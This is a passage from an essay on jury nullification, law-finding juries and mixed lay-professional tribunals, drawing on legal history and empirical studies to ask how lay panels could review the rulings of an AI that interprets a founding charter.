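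Both sides accepted that a jury can acquit against the judge's instructions, and that nobody can reverse the acquittal or punish the jurors. Gray concluded from this that the jury has the legal power to decide the law. He thought it would be very odd for the law to grant a power that nobody could ever rightfully use and impose a duty that nobody could enforce. As for uniformity, a verdict settles one person's guilt and sets no precedent. Juries were meant to give impartial justice in each case, not to make general rules for later ones.

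The argument from finality is weaker than it looks, because nobody can reverse a supreme court either, and its judges still have a duty to follow the law. Acquittals may be final only because it would be worse to let the government retry people until it wins. But Gray wrote that jurors must find out the law as well as they can, will usually accept the judge's account, and may depart from it only when their consciences are satisfied that the law is different. His argument supports jurors who check whether the judge's account is faithful to the law, and jury nullification needs a separate defence.

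The vote on the jury's right to decide the law was 7–2, though summaries often make it look closer. Bressler gives it as 5–4, which counts everyone who dissented on any issue. The syllabus of *Sparf & Hansen v. U S* lists nine justices and only two dissenters on the jury question, Gray and George Shiras. The other two dissenters, David Brewer and Henry Brown, disagreed with the majority about evidence. The majority gave Sparf a new trial because the trial judge had let the jury use Hansen's confession to the captain against him, although Sparf was not there when Hansen made it. Brewer wrote in his dissent that he agreed with the majority about judge and jury. The vote on the confession was also 7–2, because Gray and Shiras sided with the majority.

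### What remains of the right

In 2011, the constitutions of Indiana, Maryland and Georgia still had clauses making criminal juries judges of the law, but Bressler, writing that year, described them as only "technically" in effect. Georgia's courts decided before *Sparf* that the state's clause did not let jurors depart from the judge's instructions. Maryland's highest court ruled in *Stevenson v. State* (1980) that jurors may resolve real disputes about what a criminal offence consists of, but must accept the judge's instructions on all other questions of law. In *Holden v. State* (2003), Indiana's supreme court held that the state's clause gives jurors no right to disregard the law.

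Some judges still support the old right. In 2008 the federal judge Jack Weinstein said that later Supreme Court decisions had in effect overruled *Sparf*, because they define the right to a jury by founding-era practice. An appeals court reversed him without disputing his account of the history.

Chapman (2015), in *The Jury's Constitutional Judgment*, looks for a middle position. He argues that colonial juries could shape an unwritten constitution by refusing to convict, but that once the people had adopted a written one and elected a legislature, a jury had no good claim to override either. In his view, jurors should therefore accept the judge's statement of what the constitution means and apply it to the facts, and appeal courts should let the result stand if it is reasonable. Suppose a police officer shoots a fleeing suspect in the back and the suspect sues. The judge would explain the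 limits that the Constitution sets on police force, and the jury would decide whether the officer had exceeded them. Chapman thinks randomly chosen citizens bring to such judgments popular values that career officials lack. David Faigman, whom he cites, objects that juries represent the majority, which a bill of rights is supposed to protect people from.

In the benefits example, the AI interpreter would state what a hearing "in person" requires, perhaps that the resident can see and answer the official. A panel would then decide whether a video call with a failing connection was good enough. Lay people could do this well, but no one would check the most contestable step, which is deciding that a video call can count at all. Someone would also have to decide which of the panel's answers were reasonable, and if the interpreter did this, it would be reviewing the panel that was meant to check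 it.

### The same arguments applied to a machine

Harlan's argument from uniformity at first looks even stronger against a panel that reviews a machine. GPT-5 never wavered in Posner and Saran's accident case, a consistency that no court system has matched. If panels could veto such rulings one at a time, a fraudster in one town would get his benefit back and a fraudster in the next town would not. People could also ask the interpreter in advance how it would rule, and they could rely on the answer only if no panel were likely to upset it. (All this assumes that a good advocate can't talk the machine round, which the experiments on persuadability give reason to doubt.)

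However, disagreement among judges is a public sign that the law is unclear, and perfect uniformity removes it. At a piracy trial in 1817, Chief Justice John Marshall gave his own reading of the statute but told the court that two other judges had ruled in opposite ways, so he couldn't call the law free from doubt. The jury acquitted. If one model decides every case, nobody sees a conflict like that, and a misreading affects everyone at once. Uniformity is therefore a good reason not to let a panel change the result in a single case, but a much weaker reason not to let a panel's objection reopen the reading of a clause for all cases.

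The objection about hidden mistakes still holds, mainly against the panel. A machine can publish its reading of a clause for others to challenge, but a panel that only votes yes or no can hide its mistakes, as a jury can with a general verdict. Courts once partly addressed this problem with the special verdict, in which jurors reported their findings and left the legal conclusion to the judges. A panel could likewise answer separate questions about the wording and the facts, so that others could see where it disagreed with the machine.

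The case for trusting judges applies least well to AI interpreters on accountability. Curtis, whom Harlan quotes with approval, saw little danger in judges who must give public reasons and who answer to public opinion and to impeachment. An AI interpreter can give reasons, but it has no office to lose. Its makers can retrain it, but they may be the people the charter is meant to restrain. Jefferson's rule fits this situation well. A panel could leave most rulings alone and decide the law itself when a ruling concerns public liberty, or the powers of the interpreter and those who run it.

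Curtis also argued that judges hold up better than jurors when the law protects someone unpopular. This argument applies fully to a machine, which has no neighbours to please. Early criminal law suggests a partial answer, because a jury's verdict was final only when it acquitted, and a court could order a new trial after a wrongful conviction. A panel with the same one-way power could restore a benefit that the interpreter had wrongly taken away, but it could not take away a benefit that the interpreter had restored to the fraudster. It could still refuse to help him when the interpreter wrongly ruled against him. And a one-way power is only safe when the dispute is between a person and the government. The juries in Texas used only the power to acquit, and they left Black people there with almost no protection from murder.

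## Jury nullification as a refusal of consent

Defenders of law-finding wanted jurors to correct a judge who had misread the law. Jurors who nullify may accept the judge's account of the law and still refuse to convict someone they believe is guilty under it. If this is a proper job for lay people, then those who check an AI interpreter should judge whether its rulings are acceptable, and they don't have to pretend to be judging whether the rulings are faithful to the law.

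The case for jury nullification is that lawmakers write rules in advance, for situations they can only partly foresee. The public may consent to a rule against killing without having consented to punish a particular nurse for ending a dying patient's pain, and a jury is the last chance to ask whether it does. David Bazelon, a federal appeals judge, defended this role in his dissent from the majority opinion by Leventhal (1972) in *United States v. Dougherty*. He argued that some unlawful conduct is not blameworthy, and that jurors speak for the community's conscience in deciding which. He also thought lawmakers could learn from jurors' refusals, as they learned something about the morality of Prohibition when juries would not convict people for selling alcohol. On this account, even a ruling that is perfectly faithful to a charter can be one that nobody should enforce.

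### What counts as nullification

Suppose the nurse is on trial for murder and four jurors vote to acquit her. One isn't sure whether the drug or the cancer killed the patient, which is reasonable doubt. Another thinks the judge has misread the murder statute, which is law-finding. A third misheard the instructions and believes that murder requires hatred of the victim, which is an honest error. Only the fourth is nullifying, because he is certain that she committed murder as the law defines it but refuses to call her a murderer.

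*Nullification at Work?* (Hannaford-Agor and Hans, 2003), drawing on the legal scholar Nancy Marder, treats intent as the distinguishing feature of jury nullification. *Jury Nullification* (Horowitz, Kerr and Niedermeier, 2001) uses the term more loosely, to include convictions that go against the law and verdicts in which biases swayed jurors without their noticing.

Jurors who do nullify also have different motives. According to the legal scholar Darryl Brown, they may think the law is unjust, that a just law would be unjust in this case, or that the government has behaved too badly to deserve a conviction. They may also just be prejudiced in the defendant's favor. Brown considers only this last motive inconsistent with the rule of law, but all four lead to the same verdict, given without reasons.

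### Why nobody can stop it

Criminal juries can nullify because they give general verdicts, their acquittals are final, and courts can't punish jurors for their verdicts. No statute gives them this power. The protection from punishment goes back to Bushell's Case in 1670, when Chief Justice Vaughan freed the juror Bushell largely because a judge can't know what jurors believed about the facts, and so can't know that their verdict was wrong. This reasoning protected jurors' judgment of the evidence without requiring Vaughan to endorse a right to ignore the law.

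The protection is much weaker for a juror who talks. Hannaford-Agor and Hans describe a California trial in which a juror told the judge that he could not convict a man of misdemeanor statutory rape and stain his record for life. The judge asked whether he was unwilling to follow his oath, and replaced him when he said yes. In Colorado, prosecutors charged Laura Kriho, the only holdout in a drug trial, for not revealing during jury selection her involvement in the movement to legalise marijuana. An appeals court reversed the judgment against her because it relied on other jurors' accounts of her motives. A lone holdout can't acquit anyone and can only deadlock the jury, after which prosecutors may retry the case before a new one.

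### How often juries are more lenient than judges

In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges presiding over jury trials how they would have decided the cases themselves. Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues repeated the exercise on felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (2005). In both sets of results, each hung jury counts as half a conviction and half an acquittal.

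| | 1950s (3,576 trials) | 2000–01 (318 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and jury both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Judge and jury both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |

Judges and juries agreed in 78% of the earlier trials and 75% of the later ones. These figures measure only agreement on outcomes, and much of that agreement could arise by chance. If judges and juries had decided at random, while convicting as often as they actually did, they would have agreed about 61% of the time in either study.

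Outright nullification occurred in at most the 19% of trials in which only the jury acquitted. According to Leventhal, about half of the disagreements between judge and jury that Kalven and Zeisel studied seemed to involve jurors' sentiments about the law. In counties where jurors played illegal lotteries, for example, they freely acquitted people accused of gambling. But these explanations came from judges, who were guessing at what the jurors thought.

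Eisenberg and colleagues also asked the jurors, and their answers point to reasonable doubt. Where judges rated the prosecution's evidence as strong, juries acquitted in 15 of 113 cases. Where the jurors themselves rated it as strong, they acquitted in only 2 of 97. So most of these juries did not think they were freeing people against strong evidence. They seem to have wanted more proof than judges did. (They answered after the verdict, though, and a juror who has just acquitted someone has a motive to remember the evidence as weak.)

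Hannaford-Agor and Hans conclude from the same research project that nullification is unlikely in the vast majority of felony trials. They could not ask jurors about it directly, because a yes might have given someone grounds for an appeal, so they asked them to rate the law's fairness from 1 to 7. Juries that mostly convicted gave an average rating of 6.0, and juries that mostly acquitted still gave 5.3. Where a sense of unfairness mattered, they think it mostly changed how jurors interpreted the evidence. This fits Kalven and Zeisel's liberation hypothesis, as Farrell and Givelber (2010) call it in *Liberation Reconsidered*, that evenly balanced evidence frees jurors to act on values outside the law.

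Mock juries nullified the law in an experiment on civil cases that Horowitz and colleagues describe. A husband sued a car maker after a defective fuel filter killed his wife. The company had recalled the car and tried repeatedly to get the part replaced, so both sides were at fault. Some juries had to reduce damages by the husband's share of the blame. They put that share at 40% on average, and none found him blameless. Other juries heard the same facts but had to refuse all damages if he bore any blame. They put his share at 26% on average, and 45% of them found him blameless.

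That result counts against having a panel answer separate questions about the wording and the facts, a safeguard that looked promising in the early American cases. Reviewers who know what follows from each answer can adjust their answers to get the outcome they want, perhaps without realising it.

### Whether to tell jurors

In March 1969, nine opponents of the Vietnam War broke into the Washington offices of the Dow Chemical Company, threw papers into the street and poured a blood-like liquid around the rooms. At trial they barely contested the facts. They asked the judge to tell the jurors they could acquit regardless of the law, but he refused.

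Leventhal upheld the refusal while accepting that the power exists and has often done good. He compared the judge's instructions to a speed limit. Drivers go somewhat over a posted limit of 60 miles an hour, but they would go much faster if the sign told them to choose their own speed. He thought jurors already know from films, newspapers and history that they can depart from the instructions, and that without an invitation they will do so only when they feel strongly. He also wanted to protect jurors. Someone who returns an unpopular verdict can tell the neighbors that he was following instructions, but he loses that excuse if the judge has told him that the rule is his to make.

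Bazelon found this lack of candor indefensible. In his view, silence restrains conscientious jurors, who will obey the judge, but not prejudiced ones, who will ignore the judge anyway. A later survey of New Yorkers eligible for jury service, cited by Horowitz and colleagues, supports him on one point, finding that no more than 5% knew about the power. However, the public has shown little wish to spread that knowledge. In 2002, South Dakotans voted by 78% to 22% against letting defendants argue to juries that the law itself was wrong.

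Irwin Horowitz tested what happens when a judge tells jurors about their power to nullify. His mock juries each heard one of three cases with strong evidence of guilt, involving a robber who killed a grocer, a nurse who hastened a cancer patient's death, or a drunk student who killed someone with his car. Some juries received standard instructions. Others were told that they had the final authority to decide whether to apply the law, and that nothing barred them from acquitting if a conviction would be unjust. The juries told this talked less about the evidence and more about their own experiences. They were much more lenient toward the nurse and harsher on the student, but treated the robber no differently. A milder instruction, based on Maryland's, made no difference.

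Bazelon doubted that an instruction about mercy could encourage jurors to convict. The drunk driver's case suggests that he was wrong, since jurors who are told they may follow their consciences can also judge more harshly. He was right that juries would not free someone who seemed dangerous. In a second experiment, a plea from the defense lawyer also made juries more lenient toward sympathetic defendants, but the effect was weaker when the prosecutor reminded jurors of their duty to follow the law.

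Four further studies tested whether the nullification instruction makes jurors more biased, as its opponents expect. Three concerned a doctor who, cut off by a tornado, gave a patient unscreened blood that turned out to carry HIV. Irrelevant details, such as the doctor's sex and rank, swayed the mock jurors. In the fourth study, about a bar fight, mock jurors were more likely to find the defendant guilty when he had a Hispanic name. Telling jurors about their power to nullify generally did not make these biases worse. The one exception, concerning the doctor's rank, appeared among individual jurors but not in juries that deliberated. These results are moderately reassuring, though Horowitz and colleagues call the evidence fragmentary, and the biases appeared with or without the instruction.

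### Refusals in 2025 and 2026

American juries have recently rejected the federal government's cases unusually often. These include grand juries, which decide whether prosecutors may bring a charge. They hear only the prosecution's side and need only reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime in order to indict. Lartey (2026) reports in *Why Some Jurors and Judges No Longer Trust Trump’s Justice Department* that between 2007 and 2016, federal grand juries refused to indict about 15 people a year out of tens of thousands of cases. In Chicago alone, they have since refused to indict at least three people arrested during protests against immigration enforcement in the fall of 2025.

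Trial juries have been just as resistant. The Associated Press followed 102 arrests for felony assault on officers at such protests in four cities in 2025. Twelve of the cases went before a jury, and none produced a felony conviction, whereas federal prosecutors had won nearly 90% of all jury verdicts in fiscal year 2024. Some of the twelve ended in mistrials or dismissals rather than acquittals.

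The best-known refusals to indict or convict don't clearly count as nullification. In October 2026, a Washington grand jury declined to indict Cassidy Hutchinson, a former White House aide, over her testimony to Congress about Donald Trump's behavior on the day of the Capitol riot. Reason's *The failed indictment of Cassidy Hutchinson reflects grand jury resistance* (2026) attributes such refusals to politically motivated cases with inadequate evidence. If that is right, the grand jurors were applying the law. Techdirt's *Federal Grand Jury Refuses To Indict DC Sandwich Thrower* (2025) covers a better candidate. Prosecutors then charged the man with a misdemeanor, and a trial jury acquitted him although his lawyers did not dispute that he had thrown a sandwich at a federal officer. But the jurors may have thought a sandwich was too soft for the throw to count as a forcible assault, which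 would be a judgment about what the law covers.

### Judgment by people who could be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, the people who judge should be exposed to judgment themselves. A juror who convicts a driver today could be a defendant next year. Knowing this, the juror takes the driver's situation seriously, and the verdict counts as a decision that equal citizens make about one another. A machine can't go to prison or lose a benefit, so its verdict can't count as such a decision, even if it is more accurate than a jury's. The authors conclude that the legal system won't be ready for robot judges until robots can also be defendants.

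This argument is more durable than any claim that humans catch the machine's mistakes, because GPT-5's perfect score on the accident case doesn't affect it. It doesn't obviously support a right to override the law, though, since a panel could satisfy it by applying the law faithfully. It also places a burden on the person being judged, since a widow who wants her benefit back might prefer an accurate machine to a fallible neighbor who could one day be in her place.

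The history of American race relations is a serious problem for Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument that jurors should be able to change places with the defendant. In 1955, an all-white jury in Mississippi took about an hour to acquit two white men of murdering Emmett Till, a Black boy of 14. The men could not be tried again, and they soon sold their confession to a magazine. Those jurors could easily imagine themselves in the defendants' place, but none of them would ever be in Till's. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that jurors must be able to change places with the victim too. But their argument would then depend on who sits on the panel, not just on whether the panel is made up of lay people.

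Bazelon answered that outrage at such acquittals fueled the civil rights movement. The lawyer Clay Conrad puts more of the blame on the prosecutors, judges and governors who ran the system. Both may be right, but the victims' families still had no remedy. Even in the Till case, the jury foreman explained the verdict in terms that sounded like reasonable doubt, saying the state had not proved whose body it was.

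### A veto over the AI interpreter

Suppose a panel, like a criminal jury, could block a ruling against a resident without giving reasons, but could not block a ruling in a resident's favor. In the benefits example, it would block the cut to the widow's benefits but probably not the cut to the fraudster's. The veto would then correct only one of the two unfaithful rulings and fail the fraudster, who most needed the charter.

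Strictly speaking, none of this is nullification, because the panel would not be blocking a ruling it believed faithful. Suppose instead that the agency had heard the widow in person and properly found that she no longer qualified, and the interpreter had upheld the cut. If the panel then blocked that ruling out of pity, it would be nullification, a true refusal of consent. The panel cannot block a ruling that is unfaithful but lenient, such as one restoring a man's benefit after the agency had given him a proper hearing and lawfully withdrawn it.

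The record would show the same bare veto whether or not the widow had received a hearing, so a reader couldn't tell whether the panel had caught a misreading of the charter or had understood it and refused to apply it. Requiring reasons might not help much. Reviewers who feared removal, like the juror in California, would have a motive to present their sympathy as a reading of the charter, and the juries in the car case did something similar without facing removal.

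It might work better to ask each reviewer two separate questions, whether the charter requires the ruling and whether the ruling should stand for this person. A reviewer who pitied the widow could then answer yes to the first and no to the second, with less need to distort the charter. Asking the second question would reveal the power that Leventhal wanted to leave unannounced, and Horowitz's results suggest that reviewers would then use it more often. If they could use it only to block rulings against a resident, they could not act on the kind of severity that Horowitz's juries showed the drunk driver.

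## Lay assessors who decide alongside professional judges

Jurors have no lawyer in the room to correct them if they misread a statute, and they don't have to explain why if they refuse to apply it. Supporters of mixed tribunals hope that professional judges can solve both problems by joining the deliberation.

Professional judges know the law and how courts have decided similar cases, while assessors mostly add experience. Machura (2016), in *Civil Justice*, points out that judges tend to belong to a well-off middle class of state employees. Few have lived on welfare or run a small business, and those who rent out apartments may be inclined to side with landlords. Assessors also check the judge, who has to explain a proposed decision to them and listen to their objections. Hans (2012), in *What Difference Does a Jury Make?*, adds that judges who have seen many similar cases can become jaded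 and jump to conclusions. An assessor who wants to convict someone out of prejudice likewise has to defend that position to a person who knows the law.

Mixed tribunals also partly address Story's complaint that a jury's general verdict hides its legal mistakes, because a professional member can write out the reasons. Their lay members openly decide questions of law, which modern juries officially do not. German assessors have an equal vote on which legal rules apply, and they sit on some appeals. The state of Brandenburg also has lay judges on its constitutional court, which comes close to lay review of rulings on a founding charter. However, the research on assessors comes from ordinary courts.

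### How a German panel reaches its decision

A German criminal case with an expected sentence of two to four years goes to a panel of one professional judge and two lay assessors. The assessors serve for five years and typically sit on four to eight days a year. *Understanding the German Mixed Tribunal* (Machura, 2016) describes what happens on those days.

The presiding judge has already read the case file and formed a theory of what happened, while the assessors normally haven't seen the file. They get a short introduction in the judge's chambers, which may be neutral, useless, or an attempt to win them over in advance. In court, the presiding judge questions the witnesses first. The assessors may also ask questions but seldom do, partly because they don't know what is in the file.

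The three then deliberate in private. The presiding judge leads the discussion and explains the law, and they talk until they seem to agree on both guilt and sentence. Most panels never take a formal vote. If they do, the assessors vote before the presiding judge so that they can't copy the judge's vote. This rule protects them less than it seems to, because they have usually heard the judge's opinion by then.

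A conviction requires a two-thirds majority, or two of the three votes. The assessors can therefore convict or acquit against the judge's wishes if they vote together, but the judge needs to persuade only one of them to prevail. Assessors who don't already agree when deliberation begins reportedly have almost no chance of prevailing against the judge.

More serious cases go to larger panels called grand criminal chambers, which have two or three professional judges and two lay assessors, according to the City of Mainz. With three professionals, a conviction takes four of the five votes, so the two assessors together can block a conviction but can't impose one. The same limited power might suit a panel reviewing an AI interpreter.

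Córdoba's lay assessors have far more voting power. Hans and colleagues explain that the presiding judge votes only if the other ten members split evenly, so six of the eight assessors can decide a case on their own.

| Criminal court | Professional judges | Lay assessors | Votes needed to convict | Can the assessors convict alone? | Can they block a conviction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, lower court | 1 | 2 | 2 of 3 | Yes | Yes |
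| Germany, grand chamber | 3 | 2 | 4 of 5 | No | Yes |
| Japan | 3 | 6 | 5 of 9, including a professional | No | Yes |
| Córdoba | 3 | 8 | 6 of 10, or a tie that the presiding judge breaks | Yes | Yes |

German administrative courts, where people challenge decisions by the authorities, also seat three professionals with two assessors in many cases. But they decide by simple majority, so three professionals who agree can outvote the assessors. The benefits dispute between an agency and a resident would resemble these cases, where German assessors have the least power, more than a criminal trial.

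### Why the professionals might dominate

Assessors' formal voting power means little if they never use it, and status characteristics theory, which comes from research on small groups, predicts that they rarely will. When people work together on a task, they form expectations about who will be good at it, partly from visible attributes such as training or occupation. Those who seem more competent get more chances to speak and a warmer response when they do, so they have more influence on the decision.

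*Ears of the Deaf* (Kutnjak Ivković, 2015) applies the theory to mixed tribunals. Legal training and courtroom experience seem most relevant to a trial, and usually only the professional judge has them. The theory therefore predicts that assessors will say little and give way when they disagree, even though the law makes them the judge's equals.

Kutnjak Ivković tested this in Croatia in 1993 with a survey of 56 professional judges, 175 lay judges, 40 state attorneys and 102 other attorneys. The results mostly fit the theory. Lay judges seldom asked questions at trial, and the lawyers had a low opinion of the questions they did ask. Deliberations typically began with the professional judge summing up the evidence. Disagreements were rare, and lay judges rarely outvoted professionals. However, Hans (2008) reports in *Jury Systems Around the World* that lay judges said they had commented during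 deliberations more often than the professionals thought they had. Either group could be wrong, but under the theory we would also expect professionals to overlook comments from people they consider less competent.

Casper and Zeisel (1972) surveyed presiding judges for *Lay Judges in the German Criminal Courts*, much as Kalven and Zeisel had done in their study of American juries, so the findings rely entirely on the professionals' memories. According to Hans and colleagues, the study showed that assessors rarely influenced verdicts on guilt but had some influence on sentences. Casper was more positive, concluding that the assessors exercised independent judgment and brought the community's values into the courts. The two descriptions are compatible, because assessors can draw on such values more when choosing a sentence than when deciding who committed a burglary.

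*Empirical Research into the Relationships between Professional and Lay Judges*, by Badó, Feleky and Lőrinczi, starts from the same theory but finds that the pattern has changed somewhat in Hungary. It compares answers from 348 lay judges and 109 professionals, collected in 2015 and 2016, with earlier research covering 1,223 people under communism. Lay judges had become significantly more willing to state an opinion that differed from the professional's, although professionals still dominated. According to Harkai (2021), in *Excerpts from the Empirical Research in Hungary*, the head of the national court office stopped the survey midway and later allowed only an online version, which few people completed. The sample was therefore not representative, and the more active lay judges may have been more likely to answer.

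### Assessors with knowledge of their own

Labour courts are a harder test of the theory, because their lay members know things the judge does not. Researchers conducted 177 interviews about these courts in Great Britain, Germany and France, where a professional judge sits with two or more lay judges who have experience as employees or managers. They found that the professional's dominance varied with each country's institutions and with how much the lay judges' workplace knowledge mattered, although the theory and earlier studies had led them to expect that the professional would dominate. Many interviewees also said that some lay judges were readier than others to challenge the professional, and some described professionals who did more to include their lay colleagues.

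This fits the theory's basic logic quite well, though it contradicts a simple prediction that the lawyer always wins. If influence comes from seeming competent at the task, someone who has run a factory should have more influence in a dispute about how a factory works. However, Machura cites an earlier study in which lay judges in German labour courts sometimes regarded the professional as the superior expert.

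Machura's own survey of 301 lay judges in German administrative courts fits the theory less well. Machura asked them whether they had managed to uphold a view that differed from a professional judge's. Those who had read at least part of the file succeeded more often, as did those who felt that the presiding judge had given them enough opportunity to speak. But formal education and years of service made no significant difference, though both should have helped if status alone determined influence. Younger lay judges did better than older ones.

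Those answers describe success as the lay judges saw it. Machura also found a link between success and feeling accepted by the professionals, but it could run either way, because someone who has just won an argument probably feels more accepted. Reading the file is a more convincing cause because it normally comes before the deliberation, although the lay judges who read it may also have been more determined.

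### How often they disagree

In Sweden, lay and professional judges disagree in only 1% to 3% of criminal cases, according to *Jury Systems Around the World*. Glöckner and Landsberg, whom Machura cites, found that lay assessors in German criminal courts would have preferred a different decision from the professional judge's in 4% to 5% of cases. In Machura's surveys of 568 assessors in Bochum and Frankfurt, fewer than one in five said they had voiced a different opinion during deliberations.

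However, more than 70% of the assessors in the same two cities said that at least some cases during their service would have ended differently without lay participation. About half of the administrative lay judges said the same of their courts. These answers can be consistent with the low rates of disagreement. An assessor who disagrees with the judge in 4.5% of cases has about a 75% chance of disagreeing at least once in 30 cases. The assessors may also have been thinking of their colleagues' influence, not just their own.

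None of these surveys gives the share of all cases in which assessors changed the result. Open disagreement can't change many results, because it is rare and the lay members usually give way. But a judge may drop a harsh proposal after seeing that the assessors dislike it, and everyone may then believe they had wanted roughly that outcome from the start. Machura suspects that counting disagreements misses some of this influence.

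Results from countries that changed their system are hard to interpret. France turned its all-citizen juries into mixed courts under the Vichy regime during the Second World War, and conviction rates rose. The rise is consistent with professional judges pushing lay members toward convicting, but Hans warns that changes in the law or in the cases coming to trial could have the same effect.

In 2009, Japan made the opposite kind of change by adding lay judges to serious criminal trials, after wrongful convictions in death penalty cases and a conviction rate close to 100% had drawn widespread criticism. The conviction rate has never fallen below 98%. The lay judges may be deferring to the professionals, but prosecutors who bring only strong cases would also win nearly all of them before an independent panel.

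### Deference, persuasion or shared judgment

High agreement would be a problem for lay review only if assessors agreed because they felt unable to object. They might have reached the same view independently, or changed their minds because the judge gave them good reasons. *Jury Systems Around the World* proposes a rough way to separate influence from independent agreement. American and British judges agree with juries, which deliberate without them, in about 64% to 80% of cases. Members of mixed tribunals seem to agree with one another in more than 90%. The gap might be the best available estimate of how much the members influence one another.

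That estimate is probably too high. Most American defendants who admit guilt make a plea bargain and never face a jury, whereas German panels also try people who have confessed. If 40% of defendants confessed and panels always agreed about them, and panel members agreed about the rest 78% of the time, as judges and juries did in Kalven and Zeisel's study, the overall rate of agreement would be about 87% even if no member influenced another. German prosecutors and judges also screen out weak cases before trial. And Machura notes that German assessors tend to be educated, middle-class and in their fifties or sixties, so they may see a case much as the judge does.

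Even with these allowances, the professionals probably still have some influence on the lay members. Studies of several countries find that when the two groups disagree, it is mostly the lay members who change their votes. In Córdoba, more than three-quarters of verdicts are unanimous, although lay members far outnumber the professionals. When panels there split, the lay members tend to be more lenient, so they don't always see cases as the professionals do. Hans and colleagues say it is unclear whether the professionals produce this unanimity by proper or improper influence, and they cite evidence that professionals sometimes press lay members to change their positions.

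Personality doesn't seem to explain much of assessors' deference. Machura measured how readily German assessors accepted authority in general. In Frankfurt, those who accepted it more readily took part less in deliberations, but the trait had little effect overall. If deference is common, it probably comes more from the situation than from a few timid assessors.

Researchers could get better data by asking every member for a private, written opinion before and after the discussion. Matching first opinions would show shared judgment. If the assessors moved toward the judge, researchers could then give them a similar case to decide alone. An assessor whom the judge had persuaded should be able to apply the same argument to the new case, while one who had merely deferred probably couldn't. In mock trials, the judge could also misstate the law on purpose. Assessors who still followed the judge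 with the text of the law in front of them would be deferring, or at least trusting the judge more than their own reading.

That last experiment matters most for a founding charter, because existing practice suggests that assessors leave it to the professionals to judge whether a ruling is faithful to the law. According to interviews about German administrative courts that Machura cites, lay judges did not vote against the law once the professionals had explained that it was unequivocal. This deference is reassuring if the explanation is right, but it also means that lay judges would be unlikely to catch a confident misreading.

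Assessors seem more willing to object to injustice. In the administrative courts, they voiced a different view more often when they thought the court had treated someone unfairly or the likely result was unjust, though this effect did not appear among criminal assessors. So a mixed tribunal may produce rulings that are both faithful and acceptable because the professionals mostly look after fidelity and the assessors mostly look after acceptability. Its success would not show that lay people can check fidelity themselves.

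### What a review panel could borrow

On a panel that reviews an AI interpreter, an independent lawyer should hold the professional seat. If the AI held it, the AI would be explaining the charter to the people who were supposed to check its reading. The lay members might still adopt the lawyer's opinion in place of the AI's, so the procedure would have to protect their own views.

The easiest change is to have the lay members speak first. Croatian deliberations did the opposite when they began with the professional judge's summary. Hans and colleagues suggest both this change and a preliminary discussion among the lay members alone, though they present the two ideas as subjects for research. Such a discussion would help two assessors notice that they agree before a judge could persuade one of them to change sides.

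Having lay members vote separately, in writing, before the lawyer gives an opinion would protect them further. If the panel published both this vote and the final one, outsiders could see how often lay members changed their minds and in which direction. The first vote should not be binding, because members who could not change their votes would have little reason to listen to an explanation of a technical term.

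*Two Peas in a Pod* (2025) says that in practice courts often deny lay judges access to the case file, which makes mixed tribunals more like juries. One fear is that the file will prejudice them, and experiments that Machura cites suggest that professional judges themselves tend to follow the prosecutor's view. The German association of lay judges asks only for key parts of the criminal file that are unlikely to cause prejudice. For the AI interpreter, those parts would be the clause, the agreed facts and each side's arguments. The panel could read the machine's reasoning after the first vote.

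In Germany the professional judge writes the decision, even when outvoted by the assessors. Machura describes a tactic in which an outvoted judge puts obvious mistakes into the written judgment so that an appeals court will overturn it. One proposed remedy is to write down the main reasons right after the deliberation and have the assessors sign them. A panel that overruled the interpreter would need the same protection, especially if the interpreter drafted the panel's documents.

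Some lay members could also be chosen for what they know, as in the labour courts. In the dispute over hearings by video call, one member could be a former benefits claimant and another a former caseworker. Both would know how such hearings go in practice, including what an official can miss on a screen, and the lawyer could not easily dismiss that knowledge. German labour courts draw half of their lay judges from employers and half from workers, and a similar balance here would keep either side's sympathies from deciding the case. The lay members' experience would help the panel more with applying the words "in person" than with deciding what they mean.

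## Can lay reviewers separate a faithful ruling from one they like?

A review panel, whatever its makeup, can check fidelity only if its members can judge a ruling apart from whether they like it. Psychologists have good reason to doubt that this is easy. In motivated reasoning, a person starts from the conclusion they want and then finds grounds for it, usually without noticing. A reviewer who reasons this way sincerely believes that the rulings they like are faithful to the charter.

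### How people rate courts they agree with

In 2011 Dan Simon and Nicholas Scurich published a study of how lay people evaluate judges and their decisions. Participants gave favorable ratings when they agreed with a decision's outcome and negative ones when they disagreed. The pattern held for four types of judicial reasoning, although participants read that every court had followed proper procedures and heard competent lawyers. This weakens the case for lay review as a check on fidelity, because reviewers who like an unfaithful ruling may not examine its reasoning closely.

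Most people hear about court decisions from commentators, so *The Effect of Legal Expert Commentary on Lay Judgments* (Simon and Scurich, 2013) tested whether legal experts could make these ratings less dependent on the outcome, and found that they could not. Participants considered the experts competent when they endorsed the participants' preferred outcome, and incompetent when they didn't. Lay assessors, by contrast, mostly defer to the professional judge, perhaps because they have to answer the judge in person, while someone reading a commentary can easily dismiss the expert. If so, a panel may give more weight to a lawyer in the room than to a lawyer's written advice.

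Robinson and Evans (2025), in *Does Procedural Fairness Impact Public Perception of Judicial Opinions?*, used two surveys to test whether courts can win over the losing side by writing fairer opinions. In one, 861 Americans watched dashcam footage of a police chase that ended when an officer ran the driver off the road. In the other, 1,785 people watched an anti-abortion protest outside a clinic. Everyone then read a news story with an excerpt from a court's opinion. In some excerpts, the court called the case difficult, granted that the losing side had a good point and mentioned long deliberation. In others, it said that the answer was obvious and that anyone would see the facts the same way.

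In the police case, liking the outcome raised ratings of the court's fairness by 20%, while the even-handed style raised them by 5%. In the clinic case the figures were 33% and 3%. The style had no effect on whether people thought courts in general were legitimate.

Participants answered incorrectly about a third of the time when Robinson and Evans asked whether the court had found the case hard or had recognized strong arguments on the losing side. Reviewers who miss something that plain are unlikely to notice a gap in the reading of a clause. Participants who did notice the style responded to it more strongly, though still less than to the outcome. Panel members would probably read more carefully than people filling in an online survey. Because style had only a weak effect, an AI interpreter could not easily win approval for bad rulings just by sounding balanced.

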